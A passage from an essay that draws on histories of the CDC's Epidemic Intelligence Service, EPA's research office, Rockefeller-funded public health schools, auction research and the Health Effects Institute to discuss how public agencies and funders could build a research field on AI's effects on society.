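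Alexander Langmuir argued that the country already had too few epidemiologists for ordinary epidemics and would need even more if there were a slight chance of a deliberate one. The same people could do both jobs, so a training programme would be worthwhile even if a biological attack was unlikely. The government accepted this argument, and Mountin supplied the name when he blurted out in a meeting that they needed an "Epidemic Intelligence Service".

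The Korean War, which began in June 1950, solved the recruiting problem. A draft of doctors was due to start in July 1951, and doctors could meet their obligation by serving at the centre. Applications began to arrive in September 1950, several within one week. The first class of the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), 22 physicians and a sanitary engineer, reported for duty in July 1951.

The historians Fee and Brown (2001) take a much less favourable view in *Preemptive biopreparedness*, arguing that the United States had no real cause to fear a Communist germ attack and that Langmuir used the public's anxieties to revitalise his agency. In their judgement, the effort fed the Cold War climate, narrowed the scope of public health and brought no sustained benefit to health programmes across the country. Langmuir never retracted his warnings, but he admitted in the memorandum that he had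 sensed that senior military strategists had no use for germ weapons. The threat was probably weaker than he made it sound, but the posts funded because of it were still useful, since he had designed them around work that needed doing whether or not an attack came.

Even so, the centre nearly failed. Emory University provided land for a headquarters in 1947, but construction did not begin for more than a decade, and its parent body cared more about the growth of NIH. According to CDC's anniversary history, two crises secured the centre's future. In 1955 children who had received the new Salk vaccine began to develop polio. Langmuir's staff traced the cases within days to a single manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories (Schultz and Schaffner 2015, *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*), and the vaccination programme could resume. Two years later the centre tracked a national influenza epidemic, and its data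 became the basis for guidelines on who should have the influenza vaccine.

The centre then took over venereal disease control in 1957 and tuberculosis control in 1960 from other parts of the government. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, credits the centre's rise to concerns about biological warfare and expanding vaccine schedules, but also to practical services such as epidemiological advice, reference laboratories and quick local help.

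### Two years in the field

Langmuir's training began with a short course in Atlanta. The centre had too few staff to teach the first course, so it borrowed professors from Johns Hopkins, who taught by working through cases. Later, Langmuir gave much of the teaching to officers who had served only one year, because he believed people learn more from a colleague slightly ahead of them than from a senior one. These officers had three weeks to rework every exercise and had to add at least one new one. The course therefore produced teachers of epidemiology as well as practitioners.

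About half the officers then took posts at the centre or its field stations, and most of the others joined state health departments. All of them had to leave their other work when a state asked for help with an epidemic. State officials were astonished when a young epidemiologist arrived the next morning, or sometimes the same day. Every spring the officers met in Atlanta, where each presented a year's work in ten minutes and then faced ten minutes of often harsh questions. Former officers could attend, usually at the centre's expense. These meetings taught people in different states the same methods and got them used to finding each other's mistakes.

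All the money for the training came from budgets for particular diseases, and none of it was earmarked for training. The officers worked on those diseases while they learned.

The design has changed little. CDC's *What Fellows Do* puts classroom teaching at about 10% of the two years, with a month in the first July, a week in October and another week the following August. Officers spend the rest on assignments under experienced supervisors, most of them former officers. The core activities include investigating a problem in the field, analysing data, evaluating a surveillance system and writing a paper for a scientific journal.

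CDC chose 47 officers from 340 applicants for the class of 2025, according to its *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). Only 15 were physicians, and 23 were scientists with doctorates. Physicians made up 85% of the 1,091 officers who had entered by 1980, according to Langmuir's figures. He thought an epidemiologist needed a thorough grounding in medicine, but the field now trains many of its own practitioners from the start.

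### Where the officers went

Langmuir counted what 979 officers were doing after they had finished their two years.

| Occupation in Langmuir's 1980 count | Officers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private practice or business | 296 | 30% |
| Full-time university post | 278 | 28% |
| CDC | 144 | 15% |
| Other health agency or group | 74 | 8% |
| Other federal government | 62 | 6% |
| State or local health department | 61 | 6% |
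| Residency, fellowship or further study | 59 | 6% |
| Other | 5 | 1% |

He declined to give a success rate, because some doctors in private practice still reported the first cases of new epidemics. But Fee and Brown's criticism has some support, because the centre existed to serve the states, and after almost 30 years only 61 graduates worked full time for state or local governments.

Universities gained far more. By 1980, 84 of the graduates were full professors, 65 of them in medical schools, and many ran departments. Langmuir had expected some officers to move into universities but wrote that this was never a stated objective. Their move may have been the most important result for the growth of epidemiology as a field, since the professors could teach many more students than the service could admit.

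Recent graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service are more likely than earlier ones to stay in public health. The service had 4,175 alumni by February 2026. CDC reports that about 90% of graduates continue in related work and that more than a third of current state epidemiologists are alumni. *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (2022) examined 353 people who had held any of five kinds of senior or specialist post, mostly between 2000 and 2016. It found that 185 were alumni, including 29 of the 50 directors of CDC's component centres and 61 of the 175 state epidemiologists.

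These figures don't show how much the training itself contributed, because the service picks ambitious people who already want such careers and the 2022 evaluation had no comparison group. The evaluation also counted only posts for which reliable lists were available. The alumni's training placements are more informative. Two-thirds of those who became state epidemiologists had trained in a state or local health department, compared with about half of all alumni in the evaluation. Officers have some say in where they go, so preference explains part of this difference, but a placement also introduces a young scientist to a future employer. In the class of 2025, 26 of the 47 officers went to state, local or other outside partners, up from 16 of 48 the year before.

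Other countries copied the model. Schultz and Schaffner report that from 1980 CDC supported 48 two-year programmes of the same kind, covering 60 countries. By 2015 more than 3,000 epidemiologists had graduated from them.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's researchers

President Nixon created EPA in 1970 through a reorganisation plan that brought together offices for air, water, pesticides, waste and radiation from several departments. Like CDC, it began with working scientists. Its groundwater laboratory in Ada, Oklahoma, is four years older than the agency and marked its sixtieth anniversary in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *EPA Deputy Administrator Fotouhi Marks Kerr Lab's 60th Anniversary on Oklahoma Tour*, 2026).

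Most of EPA's own research came to be done by its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff in early 2025. They studied toxic chemicals, smog, wildfires, indoor air and drinking water, and managed grants to universities and companies, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump administration shuts down EPA's scientific research arm*. They also wrote the reviews of evidence behind the air quality standards, so the agency had permanent staff to meet the Clean Air Act's deadlines, which fall every five years.

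The office also set reference doses, which are estimates of how much of a chemical a person can take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. In a simple case, scientists start with the highest dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. They divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerated 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the reference dose would be 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day. Scientists divide further if the evidence is limited.

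The arithmetic is easy to check, but it is hard to choose which animal study to trust and how large the safety factors should be. A manufacturer can save a great deal of money if the number comes out ten times higher. EPA's regulatory offices have their own deadlines and may already prefer a particular rule. A separate research office let scientists settle the number before their colleagues argued about the rule, and EPA could use the same number for drinking water and contaminated soil.

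Market design never had a comparable agency. Government economists in the field worked for regulators that existed for other purposes, such as the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the radio spectrum. A field can therefore form without its own agency if other organizations provide the problems and the jobs.

### How agencies fail

A permanent agency can preserve a terrible decision as easily as a good method. In 1932 the Public Health Service and other organisations began to study the long-term effects of untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama. By the late 1940s doctors knew that penicillin worked against syphilis, but the researchers left the men untreated. CDC inherited the study in 1957 and used its staff, records and continuity to keep it going until press reports caused an outcry in 1972.

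Langmuir built the service's reputation on arriving the next morning, but an agency can also be slow. Sekar's 2024 report for Congress, *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)*, describes criticism of CDC's first laboratory test for COVID-19 and its guidance to the public. One independent investigation called the agency's culture academic and slow to respond to a changing emergency.

Sekar also points out that no single law sets out CDC's mission, structure and programmes. Congress did not write even the director's post into law until 2022. It has steered the agency mainly through annual budgets for particular diseases, and the health department has used its general powers to reorganise it. This loose legal framework helped CDC expand from malaria into polio, smoking and injuries, and also left much of the agency's structure to the administration of the day.

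The cuts of 2025 and 2026 exposed this weakness at both agencies. On 18 July 2025, EPA (2025) announced layoffs in the Office of Research and Development as part of a restructuring that it said would save $748.8 million. The agency would shrink by 23%, from 16,155 employees in January 2025 to 12,448. A smaller Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions replaced the research office. It sits within the office of the Administrator, EPA's political head. Graham (2026), in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, contrasts this placement with the earlier office's independence.

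The administration presents the change as a way to make science more useful. EPA said it had moved hundreds of scientific and technical experts into its air, water and chemical offices, and that the new unit would put research "at the forefront" of its rules and help to states. Lee Zeldin, the Administrator, said the agency would be better equipped for its core mission and more responsible with taxpayers' money. An EPA spokeswoman said all of the research office's laboratory functions would continue, according to Newser's *EPA's Zeldin*. In June 2026 the head of the new office said science at EPA was "alive and well" and pointed to work on microplastics and on PFAS, a group of very persistent chemicals (Arcand 2026, *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency*).

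Critics saw the closure of the research office as an attack on science that might embarrass the government. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, accused the administration of firing scientists while employing political appointees (House Science Committee Democrats 2025, *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Trump Administration Move to Destroy EPA ORD*). At a hearing in June 2026, Democrats said the new office put a "muzzle on scientists" (Bogardus 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*). The same article quotes the subcommittee's Republican chair, who warned EPA against stretching its scientific capacity too thin.

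The administration has a point about usefulness, because a scientist who works beside the people drafting a rule is more likely to answer their questions. But that scientist is less likely to study a problem that no current rule covers. Carpenter complained in 1976 that EPA's research followed the divisions between its laws, and moving researchers into the air, water and chemical offices will probably deepen those divisions. The Park Service's biologists similarly lost some of their independence when managers scattered them among teams of planners and engineers.

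CDC lost an even larger share of its staff. A union-backed analysis, reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*, estimated that CDC had 12,705 civil servants in March 2025. By May 2026, 30% of them were no longer working there: 3,539 had left and another 271 were on paid leave and not allowed to do their jobs.

Some programmes kept their budgets but lost their staff. Congress gave CDC $41 million for Alzheimer's disease in 2026, but nobody was left to run the programme, according to the Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026). The smoking office had $246 million and had also lost its staff. Democrats in Congress say this is illegal. The union counts roughly 50 such programmes, according to ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). Contractors were trying to do some of the smoking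 office's work. Some of the programmes collected data that researchers elsewhere relied on.

The health department replied that CDC is still meeting its critical responsibilities and is "strategically hiring" to match the agency's priorities. The union found 95 new hires between January and July 2026, about one for every six people who had been laid off or put on leave. The count comes from federal employment data, but the union represents the people who lost their jobs and has an interest in showing the damage.

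Funding and staff positions are therefore separate conditions. A legislature can approve $41 million for work on Alzheimer's disease, but the work stops if the people who know how to do it are all kept out of their jobs. The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) continued on a smaller scale. CDC selected 40 officers for the class of 2026 from 274 applicants, about a fifth fewer applicants than the year before. The cuts may have discouraged people from applying, but one year's figures are not enough to establish that.

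### The public bodies that work on AI

Several governments have set up bodies to study or supervise advanced AI. Most of their scientists test models, and far fewer study what happens to the institutions that adopt them.

| Body | Legal basis | Size | Work on society rather than models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | More than 100 technical staff in late 2025 | Some, on persuasion and social disruption |
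| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision; part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Small; Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Not among its main stated priorities |
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision of January 2024, with duties under the AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Possible under its duty to supervise systemic risk |
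| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | 40 experts | Reviews other people's research on social effects |
| US "Super Intelligence Force" | Presidential announcement of October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to an agency with its own scientists. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasize security. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by a trade association for technology companies, lists the institute's main concerns as cyberattacks, criminal misuse, dangerous uses in science and the loss of human control over AI systems. The institute is also investigating whether AI could cause widespread disruption to society or manipulate people's opinions, and it funds some outside researchers.

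*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and Oxford, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The study measured how AI can affect a person in conversation. Finding out whether a political party still needs its members once it can raise money this way would take several years of studying parties.

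The institute has no law to protect it. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised legislation to make it an independent body, but the government has not passed any. Among the American agencies, CDC grew for decades without a founding statute and EPA began with a reorganisation plan, so legislation may matter less at the start, but it matters more when a government changes its mind about an agency.

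The institute's emphasis on security raises the same issue as Langmuir's emphasis on germ warfare. Fee and Brown would expect the threat used to justify funding the posts to narrow the work. An institute that exists to prevent attacks can easily justify hiring another cybersecurity specialist, but it would struggle to justify hiring someone to count the decisions a tax office still makes without software. The EIS, however, later widened its work. Langmuir accepted any problem to which someone could even remotely apply the word "epidemic", and by 1964 he had an officer in an obstetrics department working on family planning. A security institute could widen its work too if its leaders wanted to and its ministers let them.

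The American centre has moved further towards security. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The bills before Congress would create a regulator that would also mainly evaluate models.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the five, because it supervises the companies that must assess systemic risk under the AI Act. Its AI for Societal Good unit promotes beneficial uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. The Commission's more relevant scientists work at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville, which it opened in 2023 to support enforcement of the Digital Services Act. They study the long-term social effects of large platforms' algorithms. The centre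 is a small precedent for a public team that starts with effects on society and works back to the software, though it covers platforms and not the economy or the state.

The UN panel has the widest mandate, which covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years and summarise existing research. They can't summarise a field that doesn't exist, but they could publish a list of what isn't known, as the advisory committee on air quality does. Funders would give the list some weight because the General Assembly set up the panel.

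President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A task force can coordinate departments quickly, but a scientist who wants to spend ten years on one question would have little reason to join because a president can quickly end it.

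None of the five has a duty like the one CDC used to win its argument with NIH. A state health officer with an unexplained outbreak could call CDC and expect an epidemiologist the next morning. There is no equivalent agency for a city to call when it suspects its benefits office can no longer explain or overrule its own software, so no group of young researchers is learning from a steady run of such cases.

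## Funders who pay before there is a market

When CDC ran its first course for epidemic officers in 1951, it had to borrow professors from Johns Hopkins University. Hopkins had them because the Rockefeller Foundation had begun paying for a school of public health there in 1916, when most county health officers in the United States were practising doctors who earned a little extra from the post. No client or regulator would have commissioned the school 35 years before CDC needed its professors.

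An early funder can support a student through three years of learning methods that no employer yet wants, endow a chair in a subject that has no students, or bring lawyers and economists together for several weeks to find out whether they can understand each other. A regulator that needs a number by a deadline, or a company that needs a design it can use next year, has little reason to pay for these things. The early funder can also keep paying through years when the work has no customer. It takes the risk that customers never arrive, and in exchange gets a great deal of say over what the field becomes.

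### A profession before the jobs

John D. Rockefeller's charities became involved in public health through a campaign against hookworm, an intestinal parasite that left many people in the rural South anaemic and too tired to work. The campaign began in 1909 and depended on local health officers. *The Education of Public Health Professionals in the 20th Century* (Fee, 2003) recounts that these officers worked part-time and showed little interest in the task. Many rural doctors resented orders from northerners and did not believe hookworm was a serious problem. Wickliffe Rose, who ran the campaign, concluded that controlling disease in whole populations needed a profession separate from medicine, whose members would devote their entire careers to it.

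Fee explains why nobody had already created a school of public health. Medical students paid for their schools because they expected to earn the money back, and hospitals ran nursing schools because they needed nurses. Public health offered no established career, so neither students nor employers had much reason to pay for training.

Boston had a small market for training health officers. In 1913 Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened a School for Health Officers with $1,000 in loans and a fee of $250 a year. Williams (1976), in *Schools of Public Health*, found that the school paid its 20 professors a total of $745 for their first year's teaching. In nine years it issued 82 certificates, taught another 93 students in single courses, and ended with money in the bank. But it could not award a degree or pay anyone to do research. In 1915 its director told a Rockefeller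 official that the school lacked money.

In October 1914, Abraham Flexner of the General Education Board, the Rockefeller charity for education, brought 11 public health experts and nine Rockefeller trustees and officers together for a day in New York. Hermann Biggs, New York State's health commissioner, employed 1,200 district health officers without professional training and wanted short courses and field practice. William Welch, a pathologist from Johns Hopkins, wanted a thorough scientific education and thought that the practical side "almost takes care of itself". Rose proposed doing both, with a central school to do research and train leaders and a simpler school in every state to train everyone else, much as agricultural colleges reached farmers through local agents.

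Rose and Welch were supposed to write the plan together. Welch finished his version at the last minute, removing almost everything about the state schools, and the board received it in May 1915 as the Welch–Rose report. The first school went to Welch's own university, Johns Hopkins, although Flexner and two colleagues had visited the candidates and admitted that Baltimore's general resources were inferior to those of New York, Boston and Philadelphia. The official reason, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, was the quality of the Hopkins medical school. Williams thinks the choice could hardly have been worse and blames Flexner, a Hopkins graduate who had neglected to invite MIT's William Sedgwick, the country's leading teacher of public health. Whoever is right, a handful of people settled the character of American public health training for the next two decades without having to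 explain their decision to the practitioners in the room.

But they were generous with money. Hopkins received $267,000 for the first year, nearly $1 million between 1916 and 1922, and then $6 million for a building and an endowment. Its total reached about $8 million by mid-century. Harvard got its own school in 1922. The school absorbed the Boston experiment and had received $4.5 million by 1951. The foundation also offered Britain $2 million for a school in London. The Archive Center puts the foundation's spending on public health institutes worldwide at more than $25 million by about 1929. Vincent (1929), the foundation's president, listed schools or institutes in Toronto, London, Prague, Warsaw, Budapest, Belgrade, Zagreb and São Paulo.

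The foundation connected these places through fellowships, which paid for medical graduates from many countries to study public health and later helped set up schools in 16 countries, from Norway to the Philippines. The first two chairs in epidemiology, in London and Baltimore, were in schools built with Rockefeller money. In the 1930s the foundation also paid for a study district of about 100,000 people around the Hopkins school, where researchers surveyed families house by house every three years and many doctoral students found material for their dissertations.

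The plan failed at what Rose had cared about most, which was supplying the health officers, nurses and inspectors the country needed. Fee writes that by 1930 the schools were producing a small number of highly trained scientists and doing almost nothing to meet this need. Hopkins did not award a degree to a public health nurse until 1934.

Congress created the missing demand for trained public health workers with the Social Security Act of 1935. The act gave states money for public health services, required them to set minimum qualifications for the staff they hired with it, and paid for training. States budgeted for more than 1,500 trainees, and the existing programmes soon filled up. By 1938 more than 4,000 people had received some training at federal expense. Hopkins awarded 2,682 degrees from 1919 to 1964. The comparison overstates the federal effort, since many of the trainees took courses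 of a few weeks or months, but it shows how much faster a field grows when employers are hiring.

Harvard's professors responded to the new demand by refusing to offer short courses and raising their admission standards. Other schools were less strict, and one sold public health degrees by correspondence and listed several textbook authors as faculty without their knowledge. Because the older schools existed, there were people who could recognise this as fraud and start a system of accreditation. The Rockefeller money had produced teachers and standards before the 1935 act created jobs for their students.

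The Rockefeller Foundation's own account, *How Do You Build a Field?*, is more favorable. It draws three lessons from the period: start with a problem that people already care about, give practitioners a common identity, and connect institutions to each other. These lessons seem sensible, but the account also credits the early campaign with success against hookworm, while Williams writes that Rose was unable to eradicate it in the South or anywhere else. Funders write much of the history of field-building, and they have little reason to dwell on what did not work.

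### Auctions without a seller

A government can also pay for research long before it needs the results. The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of American university research, supported economists who worked on auctions and laboratory markets well before Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993.

A simple case shows what auction theorists do. Two people bid for one item. Each knows what it is worth to her, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If the winner pays her own bid, both do best to bid half their value. The higher value averages $66.67, so the seller can expect $33.33. If the winner instead pays the loser's bid, both do best to bid their full value, and the seller receives the lower value, which also averages $33.33. This equality no longer holds when one bidder's information would change another's estimate of what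 the item is worth, or when two licences are worth more together than apart. A good choice of rules can then be worth a great deal of money. The government had no use for this knowledge while it gave radio licences away by hearing or lottery.

The National Science Foundation's list of the Nobel laureates it has supported includes two of the main theorists. Eric Maskin had grants from 1977 onwards, and a much later one covered auctions. Roger Myerson is listed for 1986 and 1993, but he had published his central paper on auctions in 1981. The agency can therefore claim to have supported the people who built the theory, but not to have funded every important step. The list also excludes everyone whose work came to nothing, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such funding succeeds.

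Theory alone would not have satisfied a seller, because real bidders make mistakes. Laboratory economists test auction rules on volunteers. The experimenter gives each volunteer a secret value for an item and pays the winner in cash the difference between that value and the price. Because she knows everyone's values, she can calculate how much of the possible gain the auction achieved. If one bidder values the item at $10 and another at $7, and the second wins, the auction was 70% efficient. Nobody can calculate this for a real auction, where bidders keep their values private. Laboratory work gave market designers a shared way to measure results before they had a real market to design.

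Caltech's history of the subject traces the university's work on it to Charles Plott and Vernon Smith in the 1970s. Neurotree, an online database of researchers and their grants, lists an award to Plott for 1976–79 to study in the laboratory how institutions influence political and economic processes. Another followed for 1983–87, and a third, for 1995–98, paid for equipment to design and test such institutions.

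Practical uses came slowly. According to an American Economic Association presentation, a later NSF grant to Charles Holt of the University of Virginia and nine colleagues partly funded several auction designs. The state of Georgia used one in 2001 to pay farmers to stop irrigating during a drought, and a group of north-eastern states used another to sell permits for carbon emissions. The US Treasury considered a third in the autumn of 2008 for buying bad assets from banks but did not use it. Seventeen years passed between Plott's first listed grant and the spectrum act, far longer than most grants last, and the NSF renewed its support when there was no apparent buyer.

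### Henry Manne's summer school

NSF was funding good economists and a field happened to result, but Henry Manne set out to create one. He was an American law professor with a degree in economics, and his subject was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to judge legal rules. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 injury and a $50 guard would prevent it. The expected harm is $100, so an economist would say the maker should fit the guard and would ask which liability rule would lead the maker to do so.

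*Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* (Gindis and Medema, 2025) describes Manne's failed first attempt, a joint committee that he persuaded the professional associations of law schools and economists to set up in 1965. It attracted famous names, including the economists Ronald Coase and George Stigler, but Stigler doubted that a committee could end the long indifference between the two professions. It completed one project. An economist finished a study of liability for defective products in the autumn of 1968, and two economists and two lawyers discussed it for a day at Stanford the following March. Only one from each profession was enthusiastic about using economics in law.

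There was no money for a second meeting, but Gindis and Medema give more weight to Manne's loss of interest, as he was by then planning a summer school. The committee expired in 1975. Manne had learned that he needed an organisation he controlled and that could raise money every year.

In 1971 Henry Manne began teaching economics to law professors in summer courses at the University of Rochester, and in 1974 he founded a Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*, the foundation of John M. Olin, a wealthy manufacturer, made its first grant in the field that year, giving the new centre $100,000. Manne later ran courses for federal judges and fellowships that put economists through law school.

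These programmes suited the problem well because the law professors who spent several weeks learning economics already had permanent posts and students. The field gained teachers without anyone having to create new professorships. More than 1,000 professors had attended by 1999. Of the 33 economists who took the law school fellowships, 16 found academic posts, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had been through a seminar. The figures for the fellows and judges come from *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), which relies mainly on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles.

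From the early 1980s the Olin Foundation paid for law and economics programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, their competitors wanted them too, and Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto followed between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989 (more than $9 million in 2017 prices), a modest price for a place in the leading law schools of a large country. Olin eventually gave about $50 million to law schools and another $20 million for individual research and special programmes, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*.

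Gindis and Medema (2026), in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, argue that Manne would have failed if law schools had not already wanted more social science. A rival movement, law and society, offered them sociology but never became well established there. Law and economics was also unusually easy to enter. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled winning tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Eager schools and easy discoveries would make any funder look effective. But the failed committee achieved very little with the same ideas and some of the same people, so regular money and a determined organiser probably made the field grow much faster.

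The ideas also suited the people who paid for them. Muehlhauser thinks the wider free-market movement succeeded largely because its recommendations benefited big business and the wealthy, and he warns that its methods may not work for causes without such backers. Kirat and Marty (2019) likewise stress the role of pro-market business foundations in law and economics, and they connect it to changes in how American judges decide cases. This capture was incomplete, because the funders could choose which discipline to bring into the law schools but could not control what everyone did with it. Many scholars in the field lean left or simply wanted law to pay more attention to evidence, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal Supreme Court justice, attended one of the seminars.

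Muehlhauser wrote his study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons for funding research on the risks of advanced AI. He concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, and that these often work, as they did in bioethics. "Often" is his impression rather than a success rate, because he chose his cases partly for their resemblance to AI and partly for the quality of the sources, and looked into most of them only briefly.

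### When both sides pay

Law professors could argue with the Olin Foundation's view of the world, but outsiders seldom have the data to challenge a biased study of a poison. In 1977 Congress required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and EPA were on poor terms, and each distrusted what the other produced. Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute, called the outcome "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. EPA's administrator and the heads of the car companies negotiated for two years, and in 1980 they launched the institute as an independent non-profit that EPA and the companies would both fund.

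The Health Effects Institute gets half of its core funds from EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines, 28 of them by EPA's count. The government's share came to $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Equal shares keep either side from dismissing the institute as controlled by the other, but they would not stop a funder from pressuring a scientist, so the institute relies on its procedures to prevent that.

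Suppose the regulator and the industry, which both fund the institute, want to know whether diesel exhaust damages the lungs. They can put the question on the agenda, but neither has a seat on the institute's independent board. A research committee of outside scientists invites proposals, picks a team and follows its progress. When the team finishes, a separate committee that had no part in choosing or supervising the study reviews the results and writes a commentary on their strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes the commentary with the team's report, whether or not the findings please either funder. It makes no policy recommendations, so its scientists never have to defend a rule they have endorsed.

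The Health Effects Institute's procedures prevent a company from picking a friendly researcher, EPA from burying an inconvenient result, and the committee that chose a research team from excusing the team's mistakes. Congress added an outside check by asking its own auditors to examine the institute. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reviews its structure, controls and credibility. The institute has funded more than 390 projects.

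The Health Effects Institute's hardest test concerned a study it had not commissioned. From the mid-1970s, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, was 26% higher than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin, after adjusting for smoking, education, weight and exposure at work. The study became central to EPA's case for its 1997 fine-particle standards, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and would not publish their records, but it agreed to let the institute organise an independent reanalysis.

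The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked a sample of the computer records against the original questionnaires and death certificates and found only minor errors. It then repeated Harvard's calculation and found an extra risk of 28%, compared with Harvard's 26%. The association held when the team used other statistical models and accounted for other features of the cities that might explain the deaths. The team also found that the extra risk was greatest among people with the least education, which nobody had expected and the team could not explain statistically.

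The report came out in 2000 and largely ended the argument over whether Harvard had calculated its results correctly. It could not prove that particles caused the deaths, because Krewski's team used data on the same people in the same six cities. But it gave a regulator and an angry industry one set of numbers that both had reason to believe, without exposing anyone's medical history.

This arrangement protects research findings better than it protects the choice of what to study. The institute's charter, quoted in Watson's *Project History and Organization*, limited it to the health effects of motor vehicle emissions. It later took up other sources of pollution, but someone who wanted to study whether cities should have fewer cars would have needed other funding. Joint funding also depended on legal pressure. The companies paid because Congress had required them to test their emissions and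 because a regulator would act on the results whether or not they took part.

### Who pays for research on AI and society

Money for studying the social effects of AI has grown quickly, and much of it has come from AI companies. The largest fund, however, comes from foundations. Humanity AI (2026), a joint initiative of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, plans to spend $500 million over five years. In June 2026, Anthropic promised an initial $200 million for research on AI's economic effects (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026). A day later, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund for studying how large numbers of AI agents behave together. The company's partners include the charity Schmidt Sciences and a British public funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).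 The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* describes the grants in detail.

Three smaller programmes are relevant here. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* covers the British government's grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* supports doctoral students who work on cooperation among AI systems. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer.

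| Payer | Sum | Date | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI (ten foundations) | $500 million over five years | Open call for $10 million of it in September 2026 | US projects on education, work, the arts and other public interests; the open call is for projects that communities lead |
| Anthropic | $200 million, described as initial | June 2026 | Research trials and evaluation of economic policies |
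| Anthropic | $150 million | June 2026 | Fellowships for early-career professionals who spread the benefits of AI in US communities |
| Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google.org | Up to $10 million, in grants of up to $1 million | June 2026; awards due in autumn 2026 | Safety of large groups of interacting AI agents |
| UK AI Security Institute | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Programme announced at the Seoul summit in 2024 | Risks from AI in public services, workplaces and infrastructure |
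| Cooperative AI Foundation | $7,600 a year per student, plus small equipment grants | Applications close in December 2026 | Conferences, computing and wellbeing for doctoral students |
| Astralis Foundation with Macroscopic Ventures | About $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million | Applications closed in October 2026 | The role of middle powers in AI |

The British grants are the closest example of early funding for a field in this area. The UK AI Security Institute defines "systemic AI safety" as the study of wider social risks from the use of AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models, and it lists building a research community among the programme's aims. Judging by their titles and summaries, about five of the 20 projects touch on whether people keep control of institutions. They include work on AI in local government decisions, AI in judicial decisions, and the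 effect of automation on operators' skills. Most of the others concern topics such as privacy, disinformation and the security of software agents.

Five grants of £200,000 come to at most £1 million for a year's work. More than 300 teams applied and reviewers thought 82 proposals good enough to shortlist, so Britain does not seem to be short of researchers who would work on social risks if somebody paid them. But a year is too short for most of what they would need to do. In that time, a researcher might persuade a council to open its files, but would not see what happened to the council after it automated its planning office.

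Anthropic's $200 million is the largest sum specifically for research, and it addresses part of the problem. Policies that keep people in work would preserve the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so trials of them would be directly useful. Anthropic's proposals also include a basic income if unemployment becomes severe and lasting. A trial could show that these payments keep families fed and happy without testing whether recipients can still make a government listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people depending on a government they cannot influence. Measuring influence would add little to the cost of such trials, but nobody has devised a measure.

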